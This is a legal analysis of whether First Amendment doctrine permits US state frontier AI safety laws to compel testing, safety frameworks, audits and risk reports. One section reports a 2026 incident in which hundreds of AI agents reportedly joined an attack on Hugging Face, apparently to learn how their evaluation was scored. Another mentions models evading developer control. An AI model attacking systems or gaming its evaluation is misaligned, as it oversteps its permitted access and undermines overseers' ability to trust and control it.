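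Illinois revived the audit requirement in SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, and it goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The framework and audit duties begin on January 1, 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

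| Duty | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test a model before release | Yes | As the developer's framework provides | As the developer's framework provides | As the developer's framework provides |
| Secure the model weights | Yes | As the framework provides | As the framework provides | As the framework provides |
| Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
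| Follow its own written policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | Yes | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

SB 1047's ban on release would have supported the conduct defense. California could have argued that the tests and records existed to enforce a rule about which models a company may release, as a restaurant's temperature log helps enforce a rule about refrigerators. The three enacted laws have no such rule. They are milder than SB 1047, which probably helped them pass, but a larger share of what they require is speech.

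A release ban might have raised a separate speech problem for developers that publish their weights for anyone to download. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held that encryption source code was protected expression and that the government could not require a license to post it online, although the court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. The panel relied on the fact that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, so its reasoning applies less well to model weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody reads. It also doesn't help a company that keeps its weights secret and sells access to the model.

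The Ninth Circuit's decisions wouldn't bind the federal appeals courts that would probably hear challenges to the New York and Illinois laws. A challenge to New York's law would go to the Second Circuit, which upheld the rule on calorie counts in 2009. But MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three state laws' definitions, requirements and enforcement mechanisms as nearly identical, so a ruling on one would be persuasive in a case about another.

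### Why a test looks like conduct

A developer isn't speaking when it moves its model weights to a more secure server or installs a shutdown switch. Under *Arcara*, a state fine for leaving weights unprotected would not trigger First Amendment scrutiny just because it left the developer less money to publish research.

Testing seems much the same. Federal law requires drug companies to run clinical trials before they sell a new drug. Carmakers have to certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, some of which specify crash tests. Aircraft makers have to show through analysis and testing that a new design is airworthy. Companies in these industries do sometimes raise the First Amendment, mostly over advertising and labels, but hardly anyone thinks a crash test is a form of expression.

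Arguments that a law regulates conduct rather than speech have recently fared poorly in the Ninth Circuit, but neither the Design Code nor California's law on workplace meetings required anyone to test a product. No court appears to have decided whether a duty to test an AI model regulates speech. SB 1047 would have presented that question most clearly, but the governor vetoed it.

The comparison with cars and drugs has limits, because in those industries the government decides what a product must achieve before a company may sell it, whereas SB 53 and the laws modeled on it leave the standard to the developer. The older rules also compel a lot of writing. A drug company must send the government its trial results and its own analysis of them, and a carmaker must put a label on each car certifying that it complies. The long history of these duties suggests that judges would hesitate to adopt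 a theory that put them all in doubt, but it doesn't show that every document connected with a safety test counts as conduct.

A challenger could also point out that a test of a language model consists of words, since the tester types questions and the model answers them. In *Chiles*, Colorado's law mostly covered conduct, but the Supreme Court treated it as a speech regulation because the counselor only talked. Under *Sorrell*, creating information is also speech, and a developer required to run a test must create information.

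This argument is probably too broad. A trucking company creates information whenever it weighs a truck, and few judges would call that speech. The Ninth Circuit cited *Sorrell* in the DPIA ruling to explain why forced disclosure triggers First Amendment review, not why a measurement that stays inside the company would. The counselor in *Chiles* was trying to communicate with a client, whereas a tester who asks a model how to grow a virus is trying to find out what the product does. A state that orders the test has no interest in her message.

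The argument becomes more plausible if the state dictates questions about a political subject. A duty to ask a model 500 questions about abortion and count the answers that lean each way would require the developer to decide which way each answer leans. By contrast, a test of whether a model can correct a mistake in a laboratory procedure has a right answer, even if only a virologist can recognize it.

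### When speech triggers the duty

California's SB 399, which protected workers who skipped an employer's political or religious meetings, shows how a rule about an act can still regulate speech. The law defined political matters to include elections, legislation, regulation and the decision to join a union. The penalty was $500 per employee for each violation, and workers could also sue for damages.

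Suppose a farm company fires one worker for skipping a meeting about a water rights bill and another for skipping a meeting about charitable giving. SB 399 would have covered only the first firing, a contrast the trial judge drew, according to CalChamber's *District Court Enjoins SB 399 Enforcement Limiting Employer Speech* (2025). The two firings differ only in the subject of the meeting.

On October 29, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled that California's SB 399 probably violated the First Amendment. Bruenig (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Invalidates CA Captive-Audience Meeting Law*, explains that the argument that the law regulated conduct failed because nobody could tell whether an employer had broken it without examining what was said at the meeting. The Eleventh Circuit reasoned similarly in 2024 about a Florida law that restricted mandatory workplace meetings on certain topics.

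The judges then applied strict scrutiny because the law depended on both the topic and the speaker. California argued that workers at a compulsory meeting were a "captive audience" who needed protection. According to the court's summary of Tallman's opinion, courts have used that idea only for content-neutral rules or where the government is managing its own property.

A duty to test passes this check fairly easily. SB 1047 would have covered a model based on the computing power and money used to develop it, and an official could have found out whether the developer ran the tests without knowing the developer's opinions. Coverage under the enacted laws also depends on computing power and, for the larger duties, revenue.

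A developer could instead rely on the exception in *Arcara* for laws that inevitably single out people engaged in expression, such as the tax on newspapers' paper and ink. Frontier AI laws apply to a few large companies whose main products generate text. Most of the duties in these laws exempt anyone with $500 million or less in revenue, much as the tax spared small newspapers. The RAISE Act also exempts accredited colleges in New York that are doing academic research on AI, so a company and a university could train similar models and only the company would have to write a framework.

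The state can make a good case for the narrowness of these laws, because every product safety law applies to a limited group. A law on aircraft, for example, covers only people who make or fly aircraft. The tax was suspicious because the only thing newspapers had done to justify special treatment was publish. Legislators chose frontier developers because of what their models might do, including running cyberattacks without supervision, and that has little in common with publishing a newspaper. The revenue threshold is harder to justify by danger alone, since a small company's model could help someone make a weapon just as well as a large company's. But a legislature can reasonably spare small companies the expense of complying.

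The law is unsettled on rules that regulate nonexpressive activity but fall mainly on people engaged in expression. The Supreme Court acknowledged in January 2025 that it had never set out a clear framework for such rules, when it upheld the federal law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. The Court assumed that heightened scrutiny applied, chose intermediate scrutiny because the law was not aimed at content, and found that the law passed. So even if a court accepted the singling-out argument against a duty to test, the developer could still lose.

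### Following one's own framework

All three enacted laws require a large developer to comply with the framework it writes. In New York, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one if a developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The RAISE Act excuses false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but not a failure to follow the framework.

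Suppose a developer's framework says that it keeps the weights of unreleased models on machines with no internet connection, and an engineer copies them to an ordinary laptop to work from home. The state could fine the developer and argue that the violation was the copying. Courts routinely enforce promises without treating the penalty as punishment for speech. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect a newspaper from paying damages for breaking its promise to keep a source's name secret. The law of promises applied to everyone, and the newspaper had chosen its own obligation.

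Suppose a second developer stores its weights on ordinary laptops and says so in its framework. The state can't fine it for breaking the framework, because the developer followed it. Both companies took the same risk, but only the first faces a penalty, because of what it published. A challenger could call this a penalty for speech, and could add that the newspaper in *Cohen* volunteered its promise, while the state ordered the developer to make one.

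The first half of that objection isn't very persuasive. If two builders pour identical foundations but only one promised a deeper one, only that builder can be liable, and nobody thinks contract law punishes speech. The second half is more serious, because a builder can turn down the job, but a large frontier developer has to publish commitments on all ten topics and is then bound by them. The state's best reply is that the developer chooses the content of each commitment, though this also means the state hasn't really decided what conduct it wants.

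Another argument draws on SB 399. Deciding whether a developer has broken its framework requires reading the framework, just as deciding whether an employer had broken SB 399 required knowing what the meeting was about. But SB 399's restriction applied when an employer discussed a disfavored subject. A framework sets the standard for the developer's later acts, as a contract does, and the state doesn't favor one developer's standard over another's. A court could accept that distinction for the duty to comply with a framework and still apply heightened scrutiny to the duty to write one.

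The closest precedent is a little-noticed part of the Design Code that required businesses to enforce their own "published terms, policies, and community standards". Judge Freeman read this as essentially about content moderation and blocked it in 2023. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit lifted her injunction against it because the requirement did not necessarily affect protected speech in all or even most cases. For example, a chess app that deletes old accounts, as its policy promises, isn't moderating content.

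That reasoning helps the states, since many commitments in a safety framework concern locks, access lists and test schedules. A company challenging the duty on its face would need to show that most applications burden speech, and a promise to keep weights offline does not burden speech. But the Design Code bound businesses only to policies they had already established, so it did not raise the problem of compelled promises. The judges also said only that NetChoice had not yet shown the requirement to be invalid.

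New York tries to discourage vague promises by requiring the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic. SB 1047 would have gone further by making the developer's protocol state its requirements objectively enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had met them. These rules make the developer's commitments easier for the state to enforce, but they also make the developer write more, and more precisely, about its plans.

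SB 1047 had a partial solution. It required developers to follow their protocols, but it also required them to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a standard that did not depend on the protocols. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how both compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. None of these factors was conclusive. A developer that stored its model weights on laptops could have been liable whatever its protocol said, and the protocol would have served mainly as evidence. Courts routinely use a company's words as evidence of its conduct, and a speech defense to that practice would be hard to sustain.

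### Audits

Illinois requires a large developer to retain "a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with the law's framework section (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, shows how such an audit could work. The auditor needs experience with specialists in frontier model safety and can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer has to show the auditor unredacted documents but can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The auditor then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and recommends improvements.

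Hiring an auditor and giving it access to records are acts that require the developer to express very little. An audit also removes much of the compelled-opinion objection that defeated the DPIA, because the auditor writes the assessment and the developer doesn't have to give an opinion on its own compliance.

The difficulty comes after the audit, when that version of the bill gives the developer 30 days to publish the auditor's report on its own website, with appropriate redactions, and a "high-level summary" of the findings. If the auditor has written that the company's internal controls are weak, the company must show its customers that criticism and restate it in its own summary. The message is someone else's, like the New Hampshire motto on George Maynard's license plate, but unlike the motto, it describes the party that has to display it.

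The restaurant's letter grade and the financial audit are closer comparisons. American public companies must hire independent accountants and include the accountants' opinion in their annual reports. An AI audit is less settled than either. Accountants apply detailed common standards, but the safety auditor in Illinois would be checking a company against rules the company wrote itself, using methods that are still new. If the framework says that weights stay offline, the auditor can verify that, but if it promises "appropriate" safeguards, the report will be closer to an opinion, and a court might not regard it as purely factual.

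A legislature could avoid most of this by having the auditor send the report to the state, which would publish it on an official website. The developer would have to give the auditor access but would not have to repeat the auditor's conclusions. The bill's sponsors may have wanted customers to see the findings on the company's own page, but a judge applying strict scrutiny would ask why the official website was not enough.

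Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois law as part of a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage AI risk to requiring them to show that their procedures work. It compares the law with audit requirements in the European Union's Digital Services Act and South Carolina's design code for children. The comparison is a useful warning because those laws also deal with online content. An auditor deciding whether a platform did enough about harmful posts has to decide what counts as harmful, the same question a website faced under the DPIA. The auditor's conclusion may still be an opinion rather than a statement of fact.

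### A bioweapons test in five parts

Suppose a state copied SB 1047's testing rules and applied them to biological weapons. A developer gives its new model 200 laboratory procedures, each containing a mistake, and the model finds 130 of the mistakes. The developer's duties fall into five parts, and a court could reach a different First Amendment conclusion on each.

The first is to run the test. The developer's staff feed the procedures to the model and virologists mark the answers. The state has a strong argument that this is conduct, even though the test uses words, because the staff are measuring a product.

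SB 1047 also required developers to keep records of their tests and results for as long as the model was available and for five years after that. This duty makes the developer write, but only to record the test procedures, the model's answers and its scores. Because of the release ban, the record also has a purpose besides informing people, which is to show whether the developer checked the model before selling it. If a court still treated the record as compelled speech, the state could rely on *Sanchez*, in which a requirement to report figures from companies' own operations survived intermediate scrutiny.

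Someone then has to decide whether a model that gets 130 out of 200 meets the legal standard, which in SB 1047 was whether it was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling critical harm. One virologist may think that such a model would save a novice months of work, while another may think the novice would still fail because growing a virus takes practical skill. As with California's privacy assessments, a state compels very little speech if it doesn't require the company to disclose its reasons.

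The conduct defense is weakest for the fourth part, the report. SB 1047's yearly statement to the Attorney General had to assess the "nature and magnitude" of the critical harms the model might reasonably cause or enable, and the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent them. The developer would have had to predict what strangers might do and give its opinion of its own precautions to the official who could sue it. Calling the precautions weak would have given the Attorney General evidence against it, while calling them strong would have looked dishonest if someone later used the model in an attack. A website writing a DPIA is in a very similar position, although it assesses harms from material such as videos rather than from a virus.

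Mitigation comes last. The developer might postpone the release, sell the model only to laboratories it has checked, or guard the weights more closely, all of which are conduct. The developer might also train the model to refuse certain questions, which raises a separate argument about the model's output.

### Separating the test from the report

Because the DPIA ruling rejected bundling, the state couldn't defend the bioweapons law's yearly statement by pointing out that most of the statute is about laboratories and locks. A court would examine the statement separately and could well block it.

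But the rule also prevents a developer from using the statement to get rid of the test. The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction against provisions that did not depend on the DPIA, and it explained when California courts let the rest of a law stand. The invalid part must be grammatically separable, so that the remaining words still make sense, and functionally separable, so that officials can enforce what is left. The legislature must also have been likely to pass the remainder without it. The provisions on handing DPIAs to the Attorney General were not grammatically separable, because they referred to a document that no longer had to exist. An expert working group on children's data survived because it could do its work without DPIAs.

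The bioweapons law would do well on the first two questions. If a court removed the yearly statement, the duties to run the test, record the result, decide and withhold a dangerous model would still make sense. Even SB 1047's security rule would have stood alone, since it required protections "appropriate in light of the risks associated with the covered model" and didn't mention what the developer had written about those risks. The state would lose an early warning, and the Attorney General might have to subpoena the test records once he suspected a problem. On the third question, a developer could argue that legislators would never have passed a testing law without a report to check compliance. That seems unlikely if the law also bans dangerous releases, because legislators would have had another reason to want the testing.

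A trade association might not get a ruling on a safety-testing requirement. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that NetChoice could not sue on its members' behalf over California's limits on personalized social media feeds, partly because individual members needed to participate in the claim. In the same case it found that a rule against showing minors a post's like count was probably unconstitutional. Whether a safety test burdens speech may likewise depend on how each developer runs it, so a developer might have to sue in its own name and explain its testing to a judge.

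The laws in force are harder to divide than SB 1047. New York put most of its safety duties into one sentence, which requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. A court could remove the duty to publish and leave the others in place, since a company can follow a policy that only its staff and the state have seen. A clause in the RAISE Act supports this by limiting a ruling of invalidity to the part of the law directly involved. But if the court held that the state can't make developers write the framework, they would have nothing to implement or comply with. The duty to test would end too, because New York requires tests only to the extent that the framework promises them. In Illinois, the same ruling would leave the auditor with little to check.

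## Whether catastrophic harm changes the analysis

If a court held that a state can't make AI developers write safety frameworks, the state would object that the stakes are far higher than they were under the Design Code, because an engineered virus could kill thousands of people, while a disturbing video may upset a teenager. But the First Amendment has no general exception for grave dangers, so a judge would have to consider how serious the harm is within the usual analysis. The seriousness of the harm could affect whether a duty compels opinion or censorship, whether a required statement is uncontroversial, how strong the state's interest is, and whether a narrower law would work.

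### Opinions about disasters

The Ninth Circuit objected to the DPIA partly because it required companies to give their views on harm to children. That objection doesn't depend on who might be hurt, since a forecast about a virus is as much an opinion as a forecast about a video. In *Sanchez*, the court applied strict scrutiny to reports that covered taxes and lawsuits.

Catastrophic harm narrows the opinion a company has to give. A company writing a DPIA had to predict what children would see and decide whether seeing it would harm them, which people judge differently depending on their values. SB 53 defines the harm by deaths, serious injuries and property damage, and a developer can treat 50 deaths as harmful without taking a contested moral position. The developer still has to judge how likely such harm is, and the *Sanchez* majority objected to compelled predictions as well as compelled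 value judgments.

Decisions about catastrophic risk still involve some value judgments. Suppose a developer thinks its new model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping someone carry out a mass-casualty attack, but also expects it to speed up cancer research. The developer's framework has to describe how it weighs such risks when deciding whether to release a model. A virologist can help estimate the risk, but she has no special expertise in whether the benefits justify it.

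Courts don't always treat a company's reasoning as protected opinion. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, courts have applied *Zauderer*'s lenient test to a federal rule that made companies disclose why they bought back their own shares. SB 53's duty to justify a material change to a framework is fairly similar, because the developer explains a decision it has already made. A duty to forecast what its model might do to the public is less like the buyback rule.

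More serious harm gives the state more reason to want a frank risk assessment, but it can also strengthen the developer's objection, because the developer has more to lose by giving one. A website that reports that autoplay keeps children up late risks some embarrassment and a penalty. A developer that reports that its model could contribute to mass casualties gives evidence to anyone who later sues it over an attack, and the report may frighten away customers and lenders.

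### Harm that passes through a model's answers

The Ninth Circuit also objected that the DPIA made companies censor speech for the state. This objection has little force when an AI system causes harm through its own actions. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, its developer can take away its passwords, restrict what it connects to or shut it down without limiting what anyone can read. The same is true when a model evades its developer's control. SB 53's cyberattack category covers only models that act without meaningful human oversight, so it mostly excludes cases where a person asks a chatbot for attack code and runs it himself.

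Weapons are different because the harm comes from someone using the model's answers. Suppose a graduate student asks a chatbot why the virus she is growing for a vaccine project keeps dying. The model could answer, but its developer has trained it to refuse such questions because the answer would also help someone make a weapon. The student loses truthful information she has good reason to want. If the developer added the refusal because of a state-ordered assessment, she is in much the same position as a teenager whose platform hides a memoir about recovering from an eating disorder.

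The comparison isn't exact, because the platform would be hiding another person's writing, while the AI developer would be limiting its own product. It also seems unsettled whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, was not prepared to hold that they were. But even if the model has no speech rights, the student could rely on her own right to receive information, which the Supreme Court has long recognized.

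Courts have occasionally let extreme danger justify a limit on technical information. In 1979 the federal government persuaded a district judge in Wisconsin to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no appeals court ruled on the order. The order is therefore a weak precedent, and the case suggests that the justification for such a limit quickly disappears once the information is public.

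SB 53 avoids part of this problem by excluding public information. If a library textbook explains how nerve agents affect the body, a developer doesn't have to count a chatbot's similar explanation as a catastrophic risk. The Design Code had no comparable exclusion, so a company had to consider harmful material on its service even if a child could find the same material in a bookshop.

The exclusion is hard to apply when a model combines public facts. A model can gather facts from forty scientific papers, correct the mistakes in them and adapt the result to a person's equipment. Each fact was public, but a developer can't easily tell whether the assembled instructions were already available in much the same form. The exclusion also affects only what a developer has to assess, so the developer can still block more than it needs to. A filter that refuses every question about a dangerous virus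 is cheaper to build than one that checks each answer against published material.

The act's approach to mitigation gives California a better defense. A large developer has to follow its own framework, but SB 53 doesn't specify which answers a model must refuse or penalize the developer just because a model gives a dangerous answer. The developer could check customers' identities, watch for suspicious patterns of use, or give approved laboratories a version with fewer refusals. It therefore has less reason to block borderline answers than websites had to delete borderline posts when facing the Design Code's penalties.

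SB 1047 would have created more pressure to restrict answers, because a developer that couldn't make its model refuse dangerous questions might not have been allowed to release it. A future law that ordered models to refuse particular questions would raise the censorship objection directly, but the state would have a better argument than California had about videos. In the DPIA ruling, the Ninth Circuit quoted the Supreme Court's statement that states have no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed." A state that restricts a laboratory procedure is concerned with what someone will do with it, not with what readers will believe. The restriction would still depend on the content of the answer, so a court that considered the answer speech would probably apply heightened scrutiny.

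### What the warning-label cases require

The Ninth Circuit has considered in several cases whether a warning about a disputed health risk can qualify as factual and uncontroversial under *Zauderer*.

The Ninth Circuit's 2019 decision in *CTIA-The Wireless Ass'n v. City of Berkeley* concerned a city rule that made shops tell customers that carrying a mobile phone in a pocket might expose them to more radio-frequency radiation than federal guidelines allow. The industry argued that nobody had proved the radiation dangerous. The judges agreed that the record contained no such proof but called this "beside the point". The Federal Communications Commission knew the danger was unproven when it set its limits about 50 times below the level that had harmed laboratory animals. The city's notice summarized a warning that manufacturers already had to put in their manuals, and shops could add their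 own comments.

Four years later, in *NAWG v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit rejected a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate under Proposition 65, California's law on toxic chemicals. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans, but the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and regulators in the European Union, Canada, Japan and elsewhere disagreed. California rewrote the warning several times, and the last version included the EPA's view. The court thought it still implied that the science was evenly balanced.

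A company can win even when scientific opinion is less lopsided than that. In 2022 the court had upheld a preliminary injunction against a similar warning for acrylamide, a chemical in some foods. The EPA and two other bodies classified acrylamide as some level of carcinogen, but others, including the American Cancer Society and the National Cancer Institute, did not. The court found the warning controversial because it favored one side of an unresolved debate.

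The Ninth Circuit reconciled the glyphosate and phone cases by explaining that "a compelled restatement of an undisputed federal requirement is not controversial", while a compelled statement of a hotly disputed scientific finding is. That distinction is a problem for frontier AI laws, because there appears to be no federal limit on how much a model may help with a pathogen, so a state can't make developers restate one. If federal officials adopted such a limit, a state would have a much stronger case for requiring developers to report whether a model had exceeded it.

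The glyphosate judges also distinguished hazard from risk. A chemical is a hazard if it can cause cancer at some theoretical level of exposure, while the risk is how likely it is to do so at the levels people encounter. The international agency had found only a hazard, so the judges considered the word "risk" in California's last warning misleading.

A test of an AI model has a similar limitation. If a model corrects 130 of 200 faulty laboratory procedures, the developer has learned about the model's capability, which is like a hazard, but not how likely anyone is to use it to kill people. A state should therefore have a stronger case under *Zauderer* if it lets the developer report the score without describing it as evidence of catastrophic risk.

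The warning cases fit SB 53 imperfectly because California wrote the cancer warnings itself. Under SB 53, a large AI developer writes its own risk summary and can say that it considers the risk negligible, so the state isn't making it endorse one side of a debate. But that freedom also makes the summary harder to call purely factual. If the state controls the wording more closely, it can reduce the room for opinion, but it is then more likely to make the developer endorse the state's view. Requiring test results is the best way to limit both problems, since they leave less room for opinion and don't require the developer to adopt the state's view.

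### A scientific or a political dispute?

A developer could probably show that AI risk is controversial, but which test applies depends partly on the kind of controversy. If the dispute is scientific, the state can lose the lenient test while the report remains commercial speech subject to intermediate scrutiny, as happened with the glyphosate warning. A political dispute is worse for the state, because it was partly why the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to the DPIA, AB 587 and SB 261.

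AI risk is arguably a scientific dispute, because researchers can investigate much of it with experiments. They can test whether a model can find flaws in software or troubleshoot a laboratory procedure, and the answer doesn't depend on anyone's politics. Congress's draft bill on catastrophic AI risk has sponsors from both parties. Many developers also accept that the danger is real. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

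That statement could matter in court. The Ninth Circuit rejected the glyphosate warning partly because it made sellers convey a message "fundamentally at odds" with their businesses. A developer that has publicly warned about extinction can't easily say the same about a duty to discuss mass casualties. Another developer might sincerely reject such fears, as the prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun long has. The court said the glyphosate sellers' disagreement counted because most of the scientific authorities supported it. There are fewer official findings on AI risk, so it is less clear how much support a dissenting developer would need.

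The dispute could be called political because people also disagree about what to do. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws. Some people think strict rules would let China overtake the United States, while others think companies are risking everyone's lives. A developer could argue that requiring it to report on catastrophic risk forces it to take part in this debate, particularly when it must explain which risks it is willing to accept.

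Much of this conflict is over who should regulate AI and how strictly, and a judge could treat it as separate from what a particular model can do. The phone case supports that approach, since the judges said that a factual statement isn't controversial merely because someone can connect it to a controversial issue. *Sanchez* supports the opposite approach for forecasts, because the majority didn't separate a company's predictions about climate risk from the political argument over climate policy. Courts would most likely treat a test score as scientific, but they may not treat an account of how much danger a developer considers acceptable the same way.

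Companies might also create a controversy to avoid a duty. A dissenting judge and several outside groups raised this concern in the glyphosate case, and the majority answered only that nobody had manufactured the dispute in that case. The concern is more serious for frontier AI because developers employ many of the leading experts and control much of the evidence. A few studies by a company's own staff could make a risk look disputed, and outsiders might not have enough access to the model to check them. A court that counts experts on each side would give companies some control over which test applies to them.

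### How much proof of danger a state needs

Preventing mass deaths is clearly a compelling interest, but a state may also have to show that the danger is real. A developer's strongest precedent is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. California relied on psychological studies that found, for example, that children made louder noises for a few minutes after playing a violent game. The majority considered these effects tiny and no different from those of cartoons. California argued that its legislature could make a reasonable prediction from competing studies, but the majority required proof of a direct causal link and said that the state bore the risk of any uncertainty. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, partly because he thought judges should defer to legislators on such technical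 questions.

The Court was far more deferential in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). The government feared that China would use TikTok to collect data on about 170 million American users. TikTok answered that this was unlikely, since China had better ways to spy. The justices unanimously upheld the law, reasoning that Congress could act on a reasonable forecast before the harm occurred. They relied on the danger to users' data and didn't decide whether the fear that China would manipulate what people saw could have justified the law.

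The contrast is partly due to the Court applying strict scrutiny in *Brown* and intermediate scrutiny in *TikTok*. National security also mattered. In 2010 the justices upheld the ban on material support for terrorist groups, even when that support was legal advice. They used a tougher test than intermediate scrutiny but still gave weight to the government's judgment about the danger, because officials often can't get complete evidence about such threats.

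Frontier AI duties look more like the security cases in that waiting for conclusive proof of the feared harm, a biological attack or an AI system that escapes control, could mean waiting until it happens. But in those cases the Court was deferring to Congress and the president, who are responsible for national security and have access to secret intelligence. California has neither that responsibility nor that access, and its long-standing responsibility for public health didn't earn it much deference in *Brown*. A federal reporting law would therefore be easier to defend on this point than a state law with the same wording.

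If a state had to justify in court why a danger is worth reporting, the lower levels of scrutiny would require less than *Brown* did. Under *Zauderer*, according to the Ninth Circuit, the harm must be "potentially real not purely hypothetical". Intermediate scrutiny is harder to satisfy when the risk is new. The National Law Review quotes the judges in the glyphosate case, who concluded that a warning about a risk "never confirmed by any regulatory body" did not directly advance California's interest in health. A developer could use that reasoning to challenge almost any required report on a new AI danger, although regulators may come to confirm such a danger through the developer's own report.

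Strict scrutiny creates a circular problem for California, which wants the risk reports partly because it doesn't yet know how dangerous the models are, but may need to know that to justify requiring the reports. A ban on video games didn't have this problem, because researchers could study the games without the ban. A judge could reasonably ask for less proof when a law gathers information without prohibiting anything, but the Ninth Circuit showed no sign of doing so for the DPIA or SB 261.

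### What the 2026 incidents add

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gives states evidence they lacked when they passed these laws. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the company was scoring their evaluation.

This evidence is different in kind from the studies in *Brown*, with which California could show only a weak statistical association between video games and aggression. Investigators could trace the attack on Hugging Face to particular agents. A developer can no longer plausibly claim that the risk of a model escaping its restrictions and attacking another company's computers is hypothetical.

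The incidents still fall well short of the harm SB 53 describes, and a developer would point out that the Hugging Face attack didn't even meet the act's reporting threshold. The state could answer that safety regulators have good reason to study near misses, and that airlines report near collisions without waiting for a crash. Even so, a near miss in computer security doesn't show that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. A court could find the evidence good for loss of control, fair for catastrophic cyberattacks, and thinner for weapons, where the state would need results from tests of whether a model can help make them.

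The state would also have to show that its reporting duty reduces the danger, and it doesn't yet have evidence like the emissions studies in *Sanchez*. The Hugging Face attack happened while SB 53 was in force, so a challenger could argue that the reports didn't prevent it. The state could respond that the attack shows why the reports need to cover more, but that is a better argument for a stronger law than for the existing one.

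### Whether a narrower law would work

A state facing strict scrutiny would also have to show why the alternatives that the Ninth Circuit suggested in the cases on children and climate would not be enough: voluntary measures, education, existing criminal laws, the state's own estimates and direct regulation. Some of these would work much less well for frontier AI.

Education and filters are the clearest example of less restrictive alternatives that don't work as well against catastrophic harm. A parent can install a filter on a child's phone, but no filter protects against a virus that a stranger has made with an AI model's help. The people at risk from the model may never have used it, so the state can't rely on them to protect themselves. Catastrophic harm strengthens the state's case more on this issue than on compelled opinion.

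Existing criminal and civil law is also less useful against catastrophic harm. It might deter a developer from carelessness, and California is now suing OpenAI under laws that aren't specific to AI. But a court can't undo a mass-casualty attack, and even a very large company might be unable to pay the damages. The threat of a lawsuit also gives a developer a reason not to write down what it knows.

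Voluntary reporting is a more serious alternative because the largest developers were already publishing safety frameworks before SB 53. A challenger would say the duty was therefore unnecessary. The state could answer that a company can abandon a voluntary practice when a competitor gets ahead. A legislature could also reward reporting, for example with limited protection from lawsuits. The state would need to explain why it didn't try that, perhaps by arguing that a developer with something alarming to hide would decline the offer.

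The state would have difficulty producing its own estimates. An official can estimate a company's emissions from its industry and size, but two AI models of similar size may behave very differently. Anyone with an account can test a model after its release, so outsiders don't depend entirely on the developer. But before release, only the developer and people it chooses can run the model. Outsiders also usually can't test a version without safeguards, read the model's training records, or see how the developer uses it internally.

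*Sanchez* helps the state on this point. As Morrison Foerster notes, the majority accepted state estimates as an alternative to Scope 3 reporting, but not to Scope 1 and 2 reporting. A developer knows its model's capabilities much as a company knows its own fuel use, but knows far less about who might misuse the model. Police and intelligence agencies may know more about who is trying to make a weapon, so a court could tell the state to collect capability results from developers and estimate the overall risk itself.

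A state could also send its own testers to the developer's offices to write the report. The developer would have to open its systems but would not have to give an opinion. This is probably the best alternative a challenger could propose. The state would need scarce experts and a lot of computing power, and the developer might find inspectors more intrusive than paperwork. Those are reasons to prefer a report, but cost alone rarely satisfies strict scrutiny, and Illinois has already shown that a legislature can give part of the job to outside auditors.

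The state could instead regulate directly by prohibiting the release of models that exceed a set level of danger, as SB 1047 would have done in general terms. To set a sensible limit, officials need to know what models can do and how well safeguards work, and much of that information comes from the developers. The reports would help enforce the safety standards that California is now preparing, but a challenger could also cite those standards as proof that the state was able to regulate the danger without compelling speech.

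The most damaging alternative for SB 53 may be a shorter version of the same law that requires developers to report their tests, scores, safeguards and incidents, but not to summarize an assessment of catastrophic risk. The Ninth Circuit similarly suggested that the Design Code could have left out harmful content. California would have to explain what it learns from the developer's overall assessment that its own experts couldn't work out from the results. It could reasonably answer that the developer understands its tests best and that a list of scores can mislead, but a judge applying strict scrutiny might not accept this without evidence.

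Most of these alternatives would matter much less under intermediate scrutiny. The state would still need to show that reports help, but it wouldn't have to prove that inspectors or incentives would fail.

The table below applies these arguments to the main duties in existing and proposed frontier AI laws. "Strong" and "exposed" describe the state's position, and the entries on tailoring assume strict scrutiny.

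| Duty | Compelled opinion | Censorship | Controversy | State interest | Tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a model | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong for informing customers; little connection to catastrophe | Strong |
| Report test results | Strong | Strong | Strong if the report describes a capability, not a risk | Strong for loss of control; less proof for weapons | Strong before release; weaker once outsiders can test the model |
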